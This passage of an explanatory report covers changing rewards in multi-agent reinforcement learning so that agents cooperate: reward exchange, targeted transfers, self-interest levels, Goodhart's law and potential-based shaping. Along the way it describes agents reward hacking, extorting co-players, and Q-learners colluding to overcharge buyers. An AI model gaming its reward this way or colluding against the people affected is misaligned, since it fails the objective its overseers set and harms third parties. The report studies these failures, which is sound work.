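# Changing rewards to make learning agents cooperate: unintended effects and the problem of specifying objectives

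## Learning agents, social dilemmas and Goodhart's law

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent receives a numerical reward and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more of it. When agents can gain at one another's expense, they often settle into behaviour that leaves all of them worse off than they could be. Designers respond by changing the rewards. They make an agent's reward depend on how the others fare, have agents share their rewards, or let agents transfer reward to one another. These changes can produce cooperation, but they can also produce behaviour that nobody wanted, because the agents learn to maximise the reward as specified, which is only a stand-in for what the designer cares about.

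### Reinforcement learning with several agents

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase the expected total of future rewards. Later rewards usually count for less. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Q-learning, a common algorithm, estimates the long-run value of each action in each state and adjusts these estimates towards what the agent experiences. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy itself in the direction that increases expected reward.

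The standard model for more than one agent is the Markov game. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function that gives the probability of the next state given the current state and all agents' actions, and a separate reward function for each agent. An agent's reward can therefore depend on what its co-players, the other agents in the game, do. If all agents have the same reward function, the game is purely cooperative, and if their rewards always sum to zero, it is purely competitive. Most of the difficulty discussed here arises in mixed-motive games, which fall between these two extremes.

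The simplest way to train agents in such a game is as independent learners, each running a single-agent algorithm on its own reward and treating its co-players as part of the environment. Each agent's environment changes as its co-players learn, so a reward function that produces cooperation early in training may produce defection later, as *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) points out.

Game theory provides terms for describing where such learning can settle. A strategy is a best response if it earns an agent the most it can get, given what the others are doing. A dominant strategy is a best response to anything the others might do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich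 and Lerer (2017) state that if independent learners all settle on fixed strategies, those strategies form a Nash equilibrium, though not necessarily a good one.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard example of a bad equilibrium is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. In the table, the first number is the agent's reward and the second is its co-player's.

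| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Agent defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) build these numbers from two rules: an agent that defects gains 1 for itself, and an agent that cooperates gives 3 to the other. An agent that defects receives 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defection is therefore dominant, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round. It also has the lowest social welfare, measured here as the sum of rewards, which is 6 if both agents cooperate, 4 if one does and 2 if neither does.

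Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, distinguish two motives for defecting. Greed is the temptation to exploit a cooperator (a payoff of 4 instead of 3), and fear is the wish to avoid being exploited (1 instead of 0). The Prisoner's Dilemma involves both motives. The Stag Hunt, in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but one who hunts it alone fares badly, involves only fear. Both games are social dilemmas, in which each agent can gain by defecting although all do better if all cooperate. In the Stag Hunt, however, an agent gains by defecting only if the other agent also defects.

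The two rules also explain why independent learners end up with a reward of 1 each. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability p and its co-player with probability q. The agent's expected reward is then (1 − p) + 3q. Raising p by 0.1 lowers that reward by 0.1, whatever q is. Most of the reward the agent can get comes from the term 3q, but in a single round it can't change q by changing its own policy. A learner that adjusts its policy to increase its own reward therefore lowers p. The co-player lowers q for the same reason, and both probabilities fall to zero.

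Experiments with repeated play have found the same result. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of independent learners on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each agent receives −1 per step for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. The agents could react to the previous round, yet they averaged −1.98 per step over 50 training runs. Repetition adds equilibria in which agents cooperate because defection would bring retaliation, but the learners did not reach them.

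Independent learners can sometimes learn to cooperate. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) proved that a Q-learner with a one-round memory, playing against a copy of itself, can move from constant defection to a policy called Pavlov, which cooperates if both agents did the same thing last round and otherwise defects. With the payoffs above, an agent that deviates from mutual cooperation earns 4 and then 1 before cooperation resumes, instead of 3 and 3. Pavlov is therefore stable when 3 + 3γ exceeds 4 + γ, which means the discount factor γ must be above one half. The proof also requires a slow learning rate and sufficiently optimistic initial value estimates.

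*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) describes a stranger exception, in which Q-learners with no memory of past rounds can cooperate for long periods because the errors in their estimates are correlated. When both agents defect, each one's estimate of the value of defection falls, while its estimate for cooperation, which it rarely updates, still reflects the time when both cooperated. Both then return to cooperating until one of them learns again that defection yields a higher payoff. The cycles vanish if the algorithm updates every action's estimate at the same speed, so this kind of cooperation results from an estimation error, not an incentive. Both groups of researchers call the outcome collusion. Their main concern is pricing software, where sellers who cooperate overcharge buyers, and the sellers' payoffs don't include the buyers' losses.

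In richer environments, cooperation is a pattern of behaviour rather than a single action. Leibo and colleagues built a game called Gathering, in which two agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other agent after two hits. Firing itself earns no reward. Agents learned to fire often where apples grew back slowly or where removal lasted a long time, and less where apples were plentiful. When the researchers matched aggressive policies against peaceful ones and recorded the rewards, most of the social dilemmas they found had the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

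### Three ways to change the rewards

In this report, the game reward is the unaltered reward that the environment gives an agent, and the training reward is the reward that the agent learns to maximise.

A designer can give an agent a prosocial reward by adding a term to its own reward that is meant to make it benefit others. Peysakhovich and Lerer use (1 − α) times the agent's own game reward plus α times its partner's. With α at one half, an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma trains on the average of the two game rewards, which is 3 if both cooperate, 2 if one does and 1 if neither does. Cooperation is now dominant for it. However, the agents have not transferred any reward to each other. If a prosocial agent cooperates while an ordinary one defects, the game rewards are still 0 and 4, but the training rewards are 2 and 4. The training rewards sum to 6, while the game rewards sum to only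 4. Willis and colleagues object that this approach often leaves unexplained where the extra reward comes from.

Redistribution leaves the total reward unchanged. In reward transfer, agents give fixed shares of their game rewards to one another. In the symmetrical case, called reward exchange, every agent keeps the same share and splits the rest equally among the others. If both agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma give away half, rewards of 0 and 4 become 2 and 2. The cooperator's training reward is 2, as before, but now it comes out of the defector's reward. A prosocial term changes the incentives of the agent that has it, whereas a transfer also gives the recipient a stake in the giver's success.

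The remaining method is to let agents pay one another for particular actions, either through gifts during play or through a contract. Suppose each agent promises to pay the other 2 for cooperating. Against a cooperator, cooperating yields 3, since the payments cancel, and defecting yields 4 − 2 = 2. Against a defector, cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1, so cooperation is again dominant. Payments can target the act that helps, which a fixed share cannot do, but in a long game the agents may need a price for every combination of actions in every state. Willis and colleagues consider this a heavy burden and prefer transfers that the agents agree on once, before play begins.

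### One designer or several owners

Sometimes a single designer trains every agent, as with a fleet of warehouse robots. Changing the rewards is then a matter of changing a training setting, and no agent has to agree to it. The designer can even give all agents one common reward. *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of test environments for social dilemmas, includes agents trained this way as well as agents trained on their individual rewards. A common reward makes it harder to work out whose action produced the reward, a problem called credit assignment. Du and colleagues describe how an agent on a common reward can become "lazy" because it cannot tell its own contribution from its teammates'.

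When agents have different owners, each agent serves a principal, the person or organisation whose interests it is supposed to advance, and changing its rewards requires that principal's consent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a principal who cares only about game reward has no reason to be the only one who adds a prosocial term, because its agent would cooperate with a defector and collect 0, where an unaltered agent would have collected 1. Willis and colleagues therefore consider added rewards unsuitable for independent, self-interested agents. An agreement that binds everyone is more attractive, since it raises each principal's reward from 1 to 3, but it has to be enforced. For enforcement, Willis and colleagues mention legal contracts, self-executing contracts on a blockchain, and programs that inspect one another's code before they interact.

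In the Stag Hunt, an agent can sometimes benefit from being prosocial even if its partner is not. Hunting together is already a Nash equilibrium, but each agent may doubt that its partner will hunt. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved for the two-agent, two-action version that making just one agent prosocial widens the range of starting beliefs from which both learn to hunt. An owner interested only in its own agent's game reward could therefore choose to make it prosocial. The result depends on the partner also learning, and Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma.

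### Goodhart's law

Whoever changes the reward, the agents then optimise the new one, often very thoroughly. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of the real objective. Changing rewards to make agents cooperate involves two proxies, one on top of the other. The training reward stands in for social welfare, and the sum of game rewards stands in for whatever the designer or the principals really want. An agent is reward hacking when it earns a high training reward in a way that fails the objective.

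Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a proxy can diverge from a goal. They imagine a regulator who cannot observe the goal, so accepts only states in which the proxy exceeds some threshold, with a higher threshold meaning stronger optimisation.

In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise that happened to raise it. Suppose a designer trains a hundred groups of agents under slightly different prosocial rewards, measures each group's total game reward over a few episodes, and keeps the best. If luck and true quality are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a group that scores 20 points above average is still better than average, but by only 10 points on expectation. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, consider this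 the easiest variant to handle, because ordinary statistical correction deals with it. The correction depends on how the noise is distributed, however. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when extreme errors are common enough, higher scores among the top performers can go with worse results.

Extremal failures occur when optimisation pushes the system into conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of fleets that each fish their own region. A larger catch means greater welfare until the total crosses a threshold and the fish population collapses. Suppose the threshold is 100. If four fleets increase their catches from 20 to 30 each, they ruin the fishery, although no fleet comes near the threshold by itself. Sharing the catch would not prevent this if the reward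 counts only this season's fish, since every fleet would then want a larger total. Demski and Garrabrant think this variant is harder to anticipate because there is little sign of the collapse in data from the safe range.

In the causal variant of Goodhart's law, a proxy tracks the goal only because a third factor drives both, so forcing the proxy up does nothing for the goal. This can happen without noise or extreme values. In Gathering, for example, plentiful apples lead to large harvests and also to little use of the beam, so a designer comparing environments would find that peaceful agents collect more. If the designer then penalised firing in an orchard where apples grow back slowly, the agents would stop firing, but apples would be as scarce as before. The penalty might still divide the harvest more evenly, but it could not reproduce the large harvests of environments where apples are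 plentiful.

An adversarial failure requires another agent with its own goals. For example, when the prosocial agent that trains on the average of both rewards cooperates with a defector, its training reward is 2 and its game reward is 0, whereas both would be 1 under mutual defection. A principal who watched only the training reward would see an improvement. The co-player only has to defect in this case, but some agents learn to exploit others actively. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), agents that take their co-players' learning into account learned to extort independent learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, steering them towards cooperating more while conceding less in return.

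Manheim and Garrabrant also class "cobra effects" as adversarial. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Payments between agents can encourage the same behaviour. For example, an agent that receives a fee each time it cleans a shared river can earn more if the river keeps getting dirty. Manheim adds that agents who pay one another for certain behaviour can create or worsen any of the failures that arise between them, even when the payments were meant to align their interests.

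## How sharing rewards makes cooperation pay

When agents share rewards, each has a stake in what its co-players earn. If the stake is large enough, an agent that tries only to increase its own training reward does best by cooperating. Willis and colleagues calculated how large the stake must be in games small enough to write down in full, and later estimated it for learning agents in richer environments. Sharing often made cooperation more rewarding for each agent, but it did not always lead to a good outcome. Agents with the same goal can still fail to coordinate, and some groups do badly for reasons that have little to do with their incentives.

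### Reward exchange

If n agents take part in reward exchange and each keeps a share s of its game reward, an agent's training reward is

s × (its own game reward) + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (the sum of its co-players' game rewards).

In the Prisoner's Dilemma of the previous section, an agent that defects gains 1 and deprives its co-player of 3. Under reward exchange, it keeps only a fraction s of that gain and loses its share of the 3, which is 3(1 − s). Cooperating is therefore better when 3(1 − s) > s, or s < 3/4. The comparison is the same whatever the co-player does, so cooperation is dominant below this threshold. With s = 0.7, for example, an agent facing a cooperator gets 3 by cooperating and 2.8 by defecting. Facing a defector, it gets 1.2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

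Willis and colleagues call 3/4 the self-interest level of this game. It is the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep without defection becoming the better choice. At exactly 3/4, cooperating and defecting are equally good. A lower level means that the temptation to defect is stronger and agents need a larger stake in one another's rewards. With similar payoffs, the level is 2/3 for the Stag Hunt and for Chicken, a game in which defecting is the better choice only against a cooperator.

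The threshold also applies to independent learners. Suppose again that the agent cooperates with probability p and its co-player with probability q. Under reward exchange, the agent's expected training reward is s(1 − p + 3q) + (1 − s)(1 − q + 3p), and raising p by 0.1 changes it by 0.1 × (3 − 4s). Without sharing (s = 1), the change is a loss of 0.1, which is why the learners drifted towards defection. With s at 0.5 it is a gain of 0.1, but with s at 0.7 the gain is only 0.02, so the incentive to cooperate is weak when s is just below the threshold.

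At s = 1/n, an agent keeps as much of its reward as it sends to each co-player. Every agent then trains on the group's total reward divided by n, called a common or team reward, and can increase it only by increasing the total. Willis and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma also requires that an agent's cooperation increase social welfare whatever the others do, so a common reward always makes cooperation dominant in such a game. The game's self-interest level therefore lies between 1/n and 1.

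Willis and colleagues look for the smallest amount of sharing that suffices, rather than sharing all the way to 1/n, because transfers may be costly and credit assignment becomes harder as an agent's reward depends more on others.

Playing the game a fixed number of times does not change the threshold. In the last round, agents need the same incentive to cooperate as in a single game. Nothing they do in the round before can affect the last one, so they need the same incentive in that round too, and so on back to the first.

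Reward exchange needs a common currency that every agent values equally, as well as an enforceable agreement. Agents may not want to sign such an agreement. In Chicken, for example, an agent that expects its co-player to cooperate anyway can earn 4 by defecting, but only 3 under an agreement that makes both cooperate. Someone also has to measure each agent's reward, which is not always possible. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) examines agents that see their co-players' actions but not their co-players' rewards, and use their own rewards to estimate how the others are faring.

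### Larger groups and targeted transfers

In a larger group, agents usually have to give away more of their reward to make cooperation worthwhile. Willis and colleagues describe a three-agent Prisoner's Dilemma in which a defector still gains 1, while a cooperator gives 3/2 to each of its two co-players. Each co-player passes (1 − s)/2 of its reward back to the cooperator, so cooperating earns an agent 3(1 − s)/2. This exceeds the s it would keep by defecting only if s is below 3/5.

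If defecting gains an agent d and cooperating gives its co-players c in total, the self-interest level under reward exchange is c/(c + d(n − 1)). With c = 3 and d = 1, it falls from 3/4 for two agents to 1/4 for ten and about 0.03 for a hundred. At this level, an agent's own reward always counts c/d times as much as any one co-player's, which is three times as much in this example. The level falls in larger groups because each agent has more co-players to share with, not because it needs a greater stake in each one.

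Some of this sharing may be wasted. In another three-agent version, the agents form a ring, and a cooperator gives the whole 3 to the next agent. Under reward exchange, each agent can again keep at most 3/5 of its reward, because half of what it gives away goes to a co-player whose choices do not affect it. If each agent instead shares only with the agent whose cooperation benefits it, giving away a quarter of its reward is enough. A cooperator then gets back a quarter of the 3 from the next agent, which matches the 3/4 it would keep from defecting. This threshold of 3/4 is the same as in the two-agent game and does not depend on the number of agents in the ring.

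Willis and colleagues represent such arrangements with a transfer matrix, which lists the fraction of each agent's game reward that goes to every agent, including itself. For the three-agent ring, the matrix is:

| | To agent 1 | To agent 2 | To agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From agent 1 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| From agent 2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| From agent 3 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Each row of the matrix sums to 1, so transfers don't change the total reward. Each agent trains on a weighted sum of the agents' game rewards, with the weights given by its column. For example, agent 1 receives 3/4 of its own game reward plus 1/4 of agent 2's. The diagonal entries are the shares of their own rewards that agents keep. Willis and colleagues define the general self-interest level as the highest value the smallest diagonal entry can have while cooperation is a dominant strategy for every agent.

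They find this value with a linear program, a standard method for maximising a quantity subject to linear constraints. The program chooses the entries of the matrix and a number z, and makes z as large as possible under these conditions:

- Every agent keeps at least z of its own reward.
- Every entry lies between 0 and 1, and every row sums to 1.
- For every agent, and for every combination of choices its co-players could make, defecting yields no more training reward than cooperating.

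The last condition makes cooperation dominant, but it also makes the solution slow to compute. It must hold for each agent under every combination of choices by its n − 1 co-players, who have two choices each, so there are n × 2^(n−1) constraints. That is 12 for three agents and about 1.1 million for 17. On a laptop, Willis and colleagues solved one test game in 0.02 seconds with 8 agents and in 86 seconds with 17, and the time roughly tripled with each added agent. With 30 agents, writing down the game alone takes about 30 billion numbers. The method is therefore practical for small groups, or for games regular enough to solve by hand.

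How much targeting helps depends on who affects whom. In a three-agent game with irregular payoffs, it raised the share that agents could keep from 0.364 to 0.487. It doesn't help in the first three-agent game, where every agent depends equally on both others, or when one central agent interacts with all the rest, since that agent has to motivate everyone out of its own reward. An intermediate case is a circle in which each agent affects all the others, but the effect halves with each step away. With the same payoffs, the general self-interest level falls towards a limit of 3/7 as the circle grows, and agents then need to share rewards with only their two nearest neighbours.

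### Partial cooperation

So far, agents have had only two choices. When they can choose how much to cooperate, a given amount of reward sharing may give them reason to cooperate partly but not fully. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a public fund. Each of n agents has $1 and can contribute any part of it. The fund multiplies each agent's contributions by k1 up to a certain amount and by a smaller number, k2, beyond it, then divides the total equally among all the agents. Both multipliers are greater than 1 but less than n.

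Contributing a dollar at multiplier k gives every agent k/n, including the contributor. Reward exchange doesn't change these gains, because they are the same for everyone. The dollar comes only out of the contributor's game reward, but under reward exchange the contributor bears only a fraction s of that loss. The contributor therefore gains overall if s is less than k/n. If s lies between k2/n and k1/n, an agent contributes until the multiplier drops from k1 to k2 and then stops.

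Suppose there are four agents, and the fund triples the first 50 cents from each and doubles the rest. Without sharing, nobody contributes, and the agents have $4 between them. If s is between 0.5 and 0.75, each contributes 50 cents, and the total is $8. They contribute everything only if s is below 0.5, which raises the total to $10. A designer who increased sharing by lowering s, but stopped as soon as the agents started to cooperate, would leave them with $8 instead of $10.

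### Estimating the self-interest level of learning agents

Most environments have too many policies to list in a table, so Willis and colleagues estimated the self-interest level by training agents in Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent environments. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples worth 1 each from six patches. Apples grow back faster where more of them remain, but a patch picked bare never recovers. In Clean Up, seven agents also pick apples, but the apples grow only if an agent cleans a nearby river, and cleaning earns no reward. The apples stop growing when pollution reaches 40%.

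Each agent learned independently with its own neural network, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method. The researchers began training with one agent and added the others one at a time, without reward sharing. Once the group was complete, they lowered s in nine steps. At the first step, an agent's own reward counted 20 times as much as each co-player's, and at the last it counted the same. Each stage lasted 9,000 episodes of 2,000 time steps, and the researchers repeated the whole procedure with five random seeds.

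The researchers started the agents with selfish policies to make the test demanding. If agents that have settled into defection learn to cooperate once sharing begins, there is probably no selfish equilibrium for them to get stuck in. Cooperation in these games is a matter of degree, so the researchers judged it by social welfare. They estimated the self-interest level as the largest s at which mean welfare was not statistically worse than at the best-performing s.

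Before the agents in Commons Harvest shared rewards, groups of two to four kept the orchard productive in all five runs, but groups of five or more picked the patches bare early on. Reward sharing was meant to reverse this collapse. An agent gets the full value of an apple it picks but bears only part of the loss from slower regrowth, and that part shrinks as the group grows. The table shows how welfare changed near the threshold once the agents shared rewards, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

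| Share kept (s) | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 (231) | |
| 0.33 | 295 (171) | 3,646 (416) |
| 0.29 | 540 (45) | 4,173 (374) |
| 0.25 | 510 (48) | 4,613 (439) |
| 0.22 | 524 (30) | 4,289 (674) |
| 0.18 | | 4,313 (504) |

In Commons Harvest, welfare nearly doubled between s = 0.33 and s = 0.29, and results varied much less between runs. The large spread between runs at s = 0.46 suggests that some groups had already recovered while others were still overharvesting. Willis and colleagues put the self-interest level between 0.29 and 0.33. An agent at 0.29 weights its own reward about two and a half times as heavily as each co-player's.

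The change in Clean Up was more gradual, and the estimate of 0.25 to 0.29 is less secure. It depends on counting the result at s = 0.29 as worse than the best one. That difference had a p-value of 0.06, and the researchers had set their cutoff at 0.1. With the more common cutoff of 0.05, the result at 0.29 would not have counted as worse, and the estimate would have been 0.29 to 0.33, the same as for Commons Harvest.

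Because s only went down, agents with lower values of s had also trained for longer, which could account for part of the improvement. To address this, Willis and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they put agents that had only played alone directly into a full group with a fixed s. Without sharing, these groups did not learn to cooperate. They learned to cooperate both at the estimated self-interest level and with a team reward, and performed best at the estimated level. They also learned to cooperate, though more slowly, when s was slightly above the estimated range. The estimate therefore seems to describe how much sharing it takes to get agents to cooperate once they have learned to defect, and agents that have not learned to defect may need less.

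In recordings of Clean Up from before sharing, three agents cleaned the river at the start of an episode, left as soon as apples appeared, and came back only when pollution had stopped the apples growing. After training with reward exchange, one of the three cleaned full-time. It picked no apples, and its only reward was its share of the others' harvest. Suppose the six other agents picked equal parts of a harvest of 4,613 with s at 0.25. The cleaner's training reward would be about 577, and each of the others would get about 673. The cleaner's game reward would be zero, so its owner would have reason to accept this role only if the transfers actually took place. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) also describes agents with shared rewards that neglect their own task to do the group's prosocial work, even when the other members of the group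 change.

### When agents with shared rewards fail to coordinate

Sharing rewards can give agents a reason to want the best outcome for the group without showing them how to reach it. Willis and colleagues illustrate this with Too Many Cooks in Prison, a three-agent game with the same payoffs as the first three-agent Prisoner's Dilemma above, except that everyone loses 1 if all three make the same choice.

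| Agents cooperating | Each cooperator gets | Each defector gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | | 6 |
| 2 | 3/2 | 4 | 7 |
| 1 | 0 | 5/2 | 5 |
| 0 | | 0 | 0 |

The game can be interpreted as a society in which people decide whether to cooperate by paying tax. Public projects are worth more than private spending up to a point, but if everyone pays, the government wastes some of the money. The best outcome therefore has two cooperators and one defector. Without reward sharing, an agent never does worse by defecting and usually does better, so the agents need an incentive to cooperate.

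Reward exchange with s = 3/5 can leave agents with a coordination problem. When two agents cooperate and one defects, the defector's training reward is 3 and the cooperators get 2 each, and none of them gains by switching. Any of the three agents could be the defector, so there are three such equilibria, and a rule that treats all agents alike cannot determine which one they reach. More sharing doesn't remove the problem. Even with a common reward, if each agent independently cooperates with the same probability p, the expected total is 15p − 9p². This is at most 6.25, at p = 5/6, which is less than the 7 they could get by coordinating so that exactly two cooperate.

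A shared signal indicating which agent should defect would solve this. The agents could also agree in advance on who defects and use targeted transfers to make that outcome dominant. In the arrangement that Willis and colleagues calculate, the defector keeps 3/11 of its reward and gives 4/11 to each cooperator, while each cooperator keeps 3/11 and gives the rest to the other cooperator. Agents have to give away much more than under reward exchange. The role of defector may also be unattractive, because the defector gets about 1.1 while the cooperators get almost 3 each.

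Learning agents can take on different roles without agreeing to, but not necessarily in the right numbers. In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) trained six PPO agents in a version of Clean Up. When every agent trained on the group's average reward, a typical run ended with four agents cleaning the river and two picking apples. The cleaners received enough reward from the pickers' apples that they did not learn to pick. When the agents put a weight of 0.2 on their own reward and 0.8 on the group average, two cleaned and four picked, and the mean reward rose by about a third, from 230.3 to 305.5.

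Radke and colleagues also divided the six agents into pairs. Each agent put a weight of 0.2 on its own reward and 0.8 on its pair's average, so in effect it kept 60% of its reward, gave 40% to its partner and gave nothing to the other four agents. The mean reward was 299.4, almost as high as with the best group-wide mixture. In two of the pairs, one agent typically cleaned while the other picked. Targeted transfers can therefore work for learning agents too, although Willis and colleagues have not yet extended their general self-interest level to environments of this kind.

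*SocialJax* tests reward exchange more broadly, in nine games. The table gives the mean return for five of them. The column headings show how much a co-player's reward counts relative to an agent's own, from 0 for no sharing to 1 for a common reward.

| Game | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
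| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 342 | 415 | 410 | 398 |

In Clean Up, agents again did best with partial sharing, earning nearly twice the return they got with a common reward. The best weight was 0.5, the same as in the Melting Pot experiments, and the best group-wide mixture that Radke and colleagues found is equivalent to 0.4. The three studies tried only a few values each, and two of them have authors in common, but in all three, agents in Clean Up did best when they weighted their own reward roughly twice as heavily as each co-player's. Some self-interest probably helps because it makes credit assignment easier, since an agent that picks an apple sees a clear effect on its own reward.

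Other games need different amounts of sharing. In Coop Mining, where agents can mine iron alone or more valuable gold together, a weight of 0.25 was enough. In Gift Refinement, where tokens gain value when one agent gives them to another, any self-interest lowered the return. Harvest: Open, a version of Commons Harvest, did best with a common reward, whereas the agents in Melting Pot had recovered with a weight of about 0.4. Part of this difference may come from how the researchers chose their thresholds. *SocialJax* takes the smallest weight that reaches 95% of the best return, and a return of 393 just misses that mark, although its gap to the best return of 420 is smaller than the standard deviation between runs. At 0.5, however, the return was clearly lower, so a self-interest level estimated in one implementation may not hold in another.

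In the Melting Pot version of Commons Harvest, agents fell far short of the best outcome even when their interests coincided. With a full team reward, seven agents together collected less than a single agent had collected alone. Each would have received more if six had stood in an empty corner while the seventh harvested as it had learned to do alone, because all seven would have shared a larger harvest. Willis and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of coordinating independent learners. An agent that stood aside while the others kept harvesting might see little benefit, so it has little incentive to learn this by trial and error. The self-interest level of 0.29 to 0.33 is therefore the point where agents did as well as this training method allowed, which was well below what the orchard could provide.

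### A game that was not a dilemma

Social welfare fell slightly when Willis and colleagues introduced reward exchange in the third Melting Pot environment, Externality Mushrooms, even though the game looks like a social dilemma. Five agents eat mushrooms of different colours. A red mushroom gives 1 to the agent that eats it, a green one gives 2, split equally among all five agents, and a blue one gives 3, split among everyone except the eater. Orange mushrooms destroy red ones. The game looks like a social dilemma because an agent gets 1 from eating a red mushroom and only 0.4 from eating a green one, and *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a technical report on the collection, classes it as one.

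Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. An agent that eats green mushrooms gets less at first but benefits later, when its co-players eat the green mushrooms that grow back. Even a purely selfish agent therefore does best by eating green ones. The agents in this experiment had already learned to do so, probably because they had started alone or in small groups, where the eater receives a larger part of the reward of 2. Sharing rewards could therefore do little to improve their behaviour. Willis and colleagues also tested mixed groups and found that welfare was highest with one defector, so the game does not meet their definition of a dilemma. They suggest that sharing made it harder for an agent to learn when selfish behaviour was useful.

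Agents that trained in a full group from the start did much worse. They ate almost nothing but red mushrooms and earned less than 40 each, although any one of them would have gained by switching to the cooperative policy. They failed to learn it because the benefit of green mushrooms arrived too late for PPO to connect it with the action that caused it. An observer who saw only the low rewards could easily have mistaken this learning failure for a conflict of interest.

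Sharing may still help here by making the better action immediately more rewarding. Under the original rules, if an agent counts a co-player's reward half as much as its own, it keeps a third of its reward. A red mushroom is then worth 0.33 to the agent that eats it, a green one 0.4 and a blue one 0.5, ignoring digestion time. This could explain why sharing raised the return in the *SocialJax* version of the game from 232 to 415. The incentives in that version may also be different, since agents did better by defecting when some of their co-players defected.

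## What a changed reward preserves and what it leaves open to exploitation

In Externality Mushrooms, even selfish agents stood to gain from eating green mushrooms, but the benefit came too late for them to learn to do so. Designers often speed up learning by adding small rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. Agents may then learn to collect the small rewards instead of doing the task. One kind of shaping avoids this risk because it never changes which behaviour is best. For the same reason, it cannot make cooperation worthwhile for agents that gain by defecting.

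### Shaping that cancels out

Suppose a robot receives 1 for every step towards a goal and nothing for a step away. It can step back and forth indefinitely, earning 1 every other step, and never arrive. A charge of 1 for each step away would remove the profit. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave a general rule for rewards of this kind. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, such as the negative of the distance to the goal. An agent that moves from state s to state s' receives the extra reward

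F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains by entering a state with a high potential, but gives the gain back when it leaves.

Over a whole course of play, these extra rewards cancel out. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second step, discounted by γ, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Every potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except that of the starting state. The agent therefore ends up with its original total minus Φ(s₀), whatever it does, so its optimal policies stay the same. If play ends after a fixed number of steps, the potential of the last state is left over and acts as a bonus for finishing there. Designers avoid this by giving final states a potential of zero. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: without further assumptions about the environment, any other added reward may lead the agent to a policy that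 is suboptimal for the original task. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is harmless, of course.)

*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extended the proof to games. Shaping lowers an agent's total reward by Φ(s₀) whichever strategy it plays, so the agent gains by switching strategies if and only if it would have gained without shaping. The shaped game therefore has the same Nash equilibria as the original, however many agents receive the extra rewards.

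The potentials may also change during training. *MARS-RA* (2026), a method for teams of embodied agents, repeatedly estimates how much each agent has contributed and uses these scores as potentials. It relies on earlier proofs that such changes preserve the equilibria. *ARMS* (2026) gives a different guarantee, that equilibria in deterministic environments stay the same if the new reward ranks each agent's possible courses of play in the same order as the old one. This guarantee would fail if outcomes depended on chance. If outcomes worth 0, 1 and 2 become worth 0, 1 and 10, their order is unchanged, but a 20% chance of the best outcome is now worth more on average than a certain 1.

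### Why cooperation needs a different game

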